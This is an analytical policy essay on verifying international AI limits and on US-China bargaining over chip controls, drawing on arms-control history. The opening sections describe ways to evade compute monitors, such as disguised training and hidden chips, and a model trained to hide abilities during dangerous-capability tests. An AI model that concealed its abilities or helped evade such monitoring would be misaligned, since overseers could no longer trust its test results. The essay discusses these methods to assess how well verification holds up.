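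The monitor depends on recordings that contain only permitted work, and inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, totaling a minute and a half, to the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of disguised training. It still flagged nearly all undisguised training, so a test with that training would not have exposed the problem. The experiment also used a tiny model, a cheat who did not adapt to the monitor, and a single chip, while frontier training uses thousands of chips at once.

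A more sophisticated cheat could carry out most of a forbidden training run in front of inspectors without their recognising it. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt tasks repeatedly, which looks like ordinary use. The developer then adjusts the model according to the results. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer that runs the attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors monitor and calculates the adjustments on a hidden 5 percent. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control what leaves the data centre as well as what happens inside it.

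### Can inspectors check tests of a model?

An agreement might allow large training runs but require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. Inspectors could record the model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and run the agreed tests on the model in a secure room. Later they could check that the publicly released model has the same fingerprint. The developer would not have to hand over the weights.

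A developer could cheat by testing one model and secretly using a stronger one, so Baker and colleagues would also check that declared models produced the outputs attributed to them. The developer could also train the model to hide an ability during tests, in which case the fingerprint would match but the result would be misleading. The secure equipment, like that for monitoring chips, is still at the research stage. Even perfect verification would only confirm a test score. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether a low score means a model is safe is a separate scientific question.

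### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades.

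The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the maximum. Existing models could stay in use. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

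The 16-chip rule makes sense on the arithmetic above, since 16 chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. But if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in just over two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. They admit this is normally a bad idea, but argue that the treaty would otherwise fail once ordinary computers became powerful enough. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of it through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions. But they are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit on a few sheets of paper.

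If other countries caught one building superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The treaty would leave existing chips intact, so a country that openly withdrew could start training quickly.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They also accept that there is no political will for the treaty today, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. The proposal is still useful for showing how much a real halt would require. It combines the lowest limit in the table, which is the hardest to verify, with research controls that would be unwelcome in a democracy.

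### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is less ambitious. The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and expects it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic leaves those three questions open, whereas Scher and colleagues would start the halt as soon as possible, end it when control of AI has a long record of success, and have a council led by Washington and Beijing settle disputes.

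It is also pessimistic about verification, arguing that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a party that cheated could take the lead. It cites the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can build verification systems, but adds that the infrastructure and trust took decades to develop and that AI does not allow that much time. Goldstein points out that the company's report never mentions China by name, although no global pause would work without it.

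A leading company risks little by promising to stop if all its competitors verifiably stop, because none of them can yet prove that they have stopped. The promise will mean more if Anthropic helps build verification methods, as it says it will, and lets outsiders test them in its own data centres. American companies could do that without waiting for a treaty.

### Is verification close to impossible?

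Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think all of this is hopeless. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the middle of their article, which includes much of the argument about verification.)

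Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model might help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist on the same day without any visible change. This is true of how people use models, but less true of how they build them. A training run of 10^26 operations leaves traces in the chip market, on the electricity grid and in satellite pictures. Dodge and Hochberg also want to deny China the "chokepoints" of chips and chipmaking tools, which requires tracking them. Still, controlling exports requires much less access than inspecting data centres inside China.

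Enforcement of existing chip restrictions has gaps. In a Singapore case, three men allegedly lied about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, and at least 11 Chinese organisations have sought to use such chips through cloud services. About a million chips are also unaccounted for, so a treaty would have to begin with an amnesty or a long hunt for existing chips, and even then some would probably stay hidden.

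Dodge and Hochberg also say that companies' secrets make effective verification impossible. The INF sensor is a reasonable counterexample, since it let inspectors check one fact about a missile without revealing the design. Kimpson's probe similarly measures electric current without accessing the model. Nobody has shown that such methods work across a whole data centre, so effective verification is better described as unproven than impossible.

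They also object that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies break it. People disagree about how sincere Beijing's stated worries about AI are. Verification research cannot fully answer this objection. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could go to a newspaper or to Congress, but a Chinese engineer would risk much more by speaking out. Whistleblowers and interviews, the methods that are ready now, would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China. Checks on China would have to rely more on sensors and secure chips, which are not ready.

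Finally, Dodge and Hochberg point out that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke several arms-control agreements. But they acknowledge that the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, which is a failure of enforcement rather than verification. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument better, because foreign governments failed to see most of it.

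Their conclusion is too strong if the limit is so high that breaking it takes tens of thousands of chips. It is much closer to the truth if the limit is 10^24 operations, or if the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve.

### Why is human involvement harder to check?

Dodge and Hochberg's point that there is nothing to count applies best to rules about use, such as the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Human involvement in a decision happens in somebody's head, perhaps for a few seconds, and may leave no trace outside a military computer. Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects made by a few companies, they need electricity, and they will still be there when an inspector comes back next month.

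A drone can look the same whether it waits for an officer's approval or fires by itself, and a software update could switch it between the two after the inspectors have left. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could point a neutron detector at a missile, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* observes that AI has no equivalent physical measurement. Even an accurate record might show only that an officer pressed "approve", and an officer who presses it 200 times an hour is probably not judging each target.

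Checking compliance properly would mean putting foreign inspectors in command posts or letting them read targeting software. A rival would then learn how an army chooses its targets and how fast it can respond, which is much more dangerous to reveal than the number of chips in a warehouse. UN weapons inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces raised the same kind of problem.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour, which others can judge by its effects. But a violation is discovered only after it has done damage. A rule requiring human control would also be hard to verify this way, because a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a machine chose the target.

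Governments could still make such a promise a little more credible. They could demonstrate their approval procedures to each other in an exercise, or agree to record who authorised each strike and hand over the relevant records if a weapon hits the other side's forces by mistake. A government could forge those records, but the victim would have its own radar tracks and radio intercepts to check them against, so a false account of one incident is riskier than a false statement about general policy.

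## Do restrictions on a rival help or hinder talks with it?

An American rule restricting Chinese use of rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and reached an understanding on military AI. The timing is consistent with the theory that pressure leads China to negotiate, but also with the opposite theory, that pressure ensures China agrees only to terms that require very little of it.

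### Why bargain from ahead?

Anthropic calls a lead over autocracies a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from them. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, the United States has gained leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as on AI governance. The reasoning is presumably that a country losing a race has more to gain from ending it, and that if it expects to fall further behind, it should settle before its position gets worse. A leader that controls the supply of chips can also offer access to them as part of a deal.

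The opposing argument is that the same weakness hinders talks. A country that cannot buy the best chips may see a proposed limit on AI as a way of keeping it behind for good. The leader also becomes more reluctant to accept limits as its lead grows, because it has more to give up. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, came close to this view on 17 November when he accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He was talking about the chip rule rather than the AI talks, but an official who believes this will be suspicious of any AI limit that leaves the rule in place.

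Whether restrictions help or hinder talks depends largely on the kind of limit being negotiated. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries froze their compute at that point, the ratio would stay at 11 to one. If they instead agreed on the same ceiling, say twice what China has, China could double its compute while the United States would have to give up more than four-fifths of its own. Beijing would probably object to a freeze because it would preserve the US lead, and Washington would probably object to a common ceiling because it would end that lead.

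A bigger lead can also improve the leader's terms without making a deal more likely. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 points to the two governments together. Each will sign only if it gets more than it expects to get without one, so they can bargain only over what remains of the 100 points after subtracting both of those amounts. The invented numbers below illustrate how new chip controls could help, hurt or make no difference.

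| Situation | Leader expects without a deal | Follower expects without a deal | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new controls | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The leader gains what the follower loses | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| The follower loses more than the leader gains | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| The leader expects to pull away, but the follower expects to catch up | 75 | 30 | −5 |

In the last case no deal is possible, because both governments think they will do better without one. Pressure works best when the country under pressure agrees that it is losing. The present situation may be close to this last case, since Bessent thinks China's chips are many years behind, while Chinese commentators expect the controls to make their companies self-sufficient.

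### Three Cold War negotiations

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would have free access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards.

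The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, while the commission was still talking. At the end of the year, 10 of its 12 members backed the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no chance of passing the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

This is the best historical case against the leverage argument. The Americans had a monopoly, which is about as large as a lead can be, and their offer was generous in one respect, since they said they would eventually give the monopoly up. But the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans alone would have known how to make more. Stalin was already determined to have a bomb, however, and might have refused any terms.

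In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected President Lyndon Johnson's appeal to limit missile defences. By November 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic arms, the Soviets had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the Americans. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences, along with a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States with 1,054. The Americans accepted this partly because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

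The 1972 agreements gave some support to both arguments. Nixon's officials had justified spending on missile defence partly as something to trade in negotiations, and they did trade it. But they kept limits on multiple warheads out of the deal because the United States was ahead in that technology. The Soviet Union then fitted multiple warheads to its own, larger missiles, and by the late 1970s American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

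People still argue about why the Soviet Union agreed to the missile treaty of 1987. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would respond to the Soviet SS-20 missiles by stationing 572 American missiles in western Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both. In 1981 Ronald Reagan said he would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. The Soviet delegates refused, and they walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987.

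Those who credit pressure point out that Moscow eventually accepted roughly what it had rejected in 1981. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and in February 1987 stopped insisting that the same deal limit the American missile-defence programme. Pressure alone was not enough, since the American missiles had been in Europe for 16 months under his predecessors without producing an agreement. But without the missiles, the United States would have had nothing to remove in return.

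The closest Cold War equivalent of chip controls was a Western embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. It began in 1949 and outlasted both the 1972 and 1987 arms control agreements. In 1987, Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol and demanded sanctions. Five months later, Gorbachev still came to Washington to sign that year's treaty.

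Three negotiations between the same two countries are too few to establish how often leverage works, especially since the leaders, weapons and means of inspection changed from one negotiation to the next. But they do rule out the strongest claims on each side. An enormous lead did not produce an agreement in 1946, and neither an embargo nor a missile deployment prevented one in 1987.

Rivals can reach agreements even when one is much stronger. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They could still test underground, so the Soviet Union was free to catch up. A weaker rival may find it easier to accept a rule that doesn't lock in its disadvantage.

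The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, whereas China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to a pre-emptive American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it still refused to discuss limits. Ferguson partly answers this by arguing that Harry Truman's government showed more restraint than Trump's does, so Xi has more to fear.

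But fear does not necessarily lead to negotiation. Ferguson himself thinks China may try to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenging the United States to stop it. If he is right, tighter chip controls give China more reason to try.

### How has China reacted to pressure?

China's best-known refusal to talk was over US arms sales to Taiwan, not chip controls. On 17 July 2024 its foreign ministry cited continued sales when it said it would hold off on further nuclear arms-control consultations, which had last taken place the previous November. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had announced since December 2023. The largest consisted of drones and loitering munitions.

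China suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that Washington was entirely to blame, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking the talks to the sales made an arms race more likely. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, suggests that Chinese leaders may have had other reasons, since earlier talks between the two countries' arms-control experts had been disappointing. Even without the sales, China had little wish to discuss limits, because it had about 500 warheads to America's 3,700.

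China did not stop all talks. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Biden and Xi issued it in November 2024, so their officials were presumably working on it both before and after the July suspension. China put off talks that might have restricted its arsenal but kept negotiating a promise that did not restrict it.

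Sullivan also describes an obstacle unrelated to American restrictions. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would reveal a difference between Beijing and Moscow. A rival may be slow to agree for reasons that neither pressure nor concessions can do much to change.

China applied pressure of its own in October 2025, when it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, they agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Each government used its restrictions to win relief from the other's, but neither secured any limit on AI.

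A year later, on 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of its AI technology, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The ban would include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defence.

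The details suggest that China's proposed changes to its export controls are not retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and that the draft exempts technology developers have already made public. A government trying to punish American customers would be unlikely to leave them this much access. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the ministries were worried about misuse of the technology.

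Routine controls can still become bargaining tools. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant who pointed out that exporters would have to register immediately, even for exports already under way. In the same article, Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society warns that the United States might soon retaliate. On 20 October, China itself complained about an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

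Disputes over restrictions have not stopped the US-China dialogue on AI so far. In June 2026, weeks after Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue, Washington moved to close gaps in its chip rules. China's commerce ministry demanded that the US "correct its erroneous practices", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The two governments still held the dialogue's first meeting in September.

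In November the ministry said the rule on rented chips departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later. Bessent had proposed the AI alert system to China, and his department also wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS's announcement (2026).

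Chip controls clearly do not make all talks impossible, but it is harder to show that they help. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions require little sacrifice from China, and Xi had other reasons to meet Trump, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Talks can also weaken the controls, as they may have done in the Megaspeed case. Nobody has tested whether China would accept a binding limit on AI while the United States tightened its chip rules.

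### Four ways to combine pressure and talks

Several writers want the United States to compete and negotiate at once, but they disagree about what it should offer. Besides Sullivan and Ferguson, they include Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, and the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

| Proposal | Kept out of the bargaining | What the two sides would trade | Order |
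|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | The American lead | Cooperation on shared risks, with no concessions on technology | Senior officials talk now, while competition continues |
| Brundage and Werner | America's effort to stay ahead | American reassurance and Chinese restraint, with safety limits on both | Reassure Beijing, then negotiate limits and ways to check them |
| Ferguson | Nothing specified | Mutual restraint, and joint control over the spread of dangerous models | Détente as soon as possible |
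| Belfield | Membership of an American-led AI project | Access to advanced chips in return for certified safety rules | Domestic rules and alliances first, agreements with adversaries last |

Sullivan's plan is the closest to what the two governments are doing. It requires the least of either government, so it is the easiest to start, but it may also achieve the least. His own example is discouraging because the best AI models now improve enormously in the time it took to agree on that one statement about nuclear weapons. Sullivan accepts that progress will be slow and sees this as a reason to start now.

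Brundage and Werner think chip controls have slowed China but can only delay its development of very powerful AI. China has enough skilled engineers, they argue, and each tenfold increase in compute makes a model much less than ten times better, so the United States cannot rely on scale forever. They therefore think the United States should use its lead as time to get a deal. They would start by assuring Beijing that the United States does not mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Otherwise, they warn, China might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a national champion or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan.

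This assurance would not require Washington to give up any chips, but it conflicts with part of the case for democratic leadership. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, which Brundage and Werner want the United States to promise not to do. They also suggest that a deal could be easier if the United States cared less about promoting a liberal international order. Beijing might not believe the promise, since the next president could drop it. Brundage and Werner recommend actions that are easier to observe, such as spending public money to fix flaws in open-source software that everyone uses.

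Ferguson would go furthest in restraining the leader. He wants American companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two governments would then use their dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos Preview from spreading, much as nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb. He argues that the United States cannot afford an arms race because it has spent more on debt interest than on defence since 2024.

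Part of the plan Ferguson published in June is already out of date. By August anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking skills. The two governments would have to set the threshold higher and agree on it before the next such model appeared. He also doesn't say whether the United States would have to relax its chip controls, which is probably the first thing China would ask.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set safety standards for the largest training runs and check that countries enforce them. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries the agency had certified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Existing American controls deny China the best chips whatever it does about safety, but under Belfield's agreement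 it could regain access by being certified.

He would still keep China out of a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies trained the most advanced models, because the risk of espionage would be too high. But he thinks such a project would frighten Beijing less than a purely American one, since Washington would struggle to plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing. The partners could also show China edited versions of their risk assessments.

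Belfield acknowledges that excluded countries may see his scheme as unfair, a complaint many have made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear comparison is also weak because the Soviet Union helped write that treaty, whereas Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, which would then have to accept rules its rivals had written. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which is much too slow if Anthropic is right that the decisive period ends around 2028.

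### Should chip controls be for sale?

Anthropic wants a lead partly for leverage, but it does not say what China could do to have the controls relaxed. If the controls will stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to change its behaviour. NATO was clearer in 1979, when it announced its missile deployment together with an offer to negotiate. The Soviet Union knew what the missiles were for and, from 1981, what it would have to give up to get rid of them.

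The main drawback of trading chips for promises is that the United States could not easily get the chips back. China could break its promise the month after delivery and still use them for years. Belfield points out that chips quickly go out of date, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. He also describes chips that would need regular permission from abroad to keep working, and others that customers could not link into the large clusters that frontier training requires.

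China might refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, had hidden security flaws. Nvidia denied this. Chinese companies have also ordered few of the more powerful H200s. In return for a limit on AI, Beijing might therefore want much more, such as the machines for making advanced chips. That concession would be almost impossible to reverse.

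A government that is willing to trade away its export controls may accept the wrong concession in return. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. Magnets matter to carmakers and weapons factories, but getting them does nothing to make AI safer. The Dutch and Japanese governments might also stop cooperating if Washington traded its controls for commercial favours, because their own companies have given up sales of chipmaking equipment in the name of security.

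Treating the controls as non-negotiable avoids these problems and is simpler to explain. It suits talks about accidents, because both countries gain from a prompt warning and neither should need chips in return for giving one. The two governments took this approach to the alert system in September.

Refusing to negotiate over chip controls makes it harder to agree on a limit on training. The United States would have to offer something else of comparable value, such as cuts in its own compute or a promise to hold back its best models. Otherwise it would be asking China to accept a cap while remaining short of chips, which is close to what the Soviet Union rejected in 1946. The refusal may also waste leverage, because chip access will be worth less to Beijing once Chinese factories can supply most of what it needs. Anthropic cites forecasts that the gap between the two countries will still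 be widening in 2027, so Washington has some time, but it will feel the least need to negotiate while its leverage is greatest.

A verified cap on computing power would make the choice easier. The controls exist to limit China's computing power, so if inspectors could confirm that both countries were staying under an agreed cap, the United States could sell China chips up to that cap at much less risk. It could release the chips in stages as China opened its data centres, and stop if China shut the inspectors out. But the monitoring would have to work before the chips arrived, and it is not ready.
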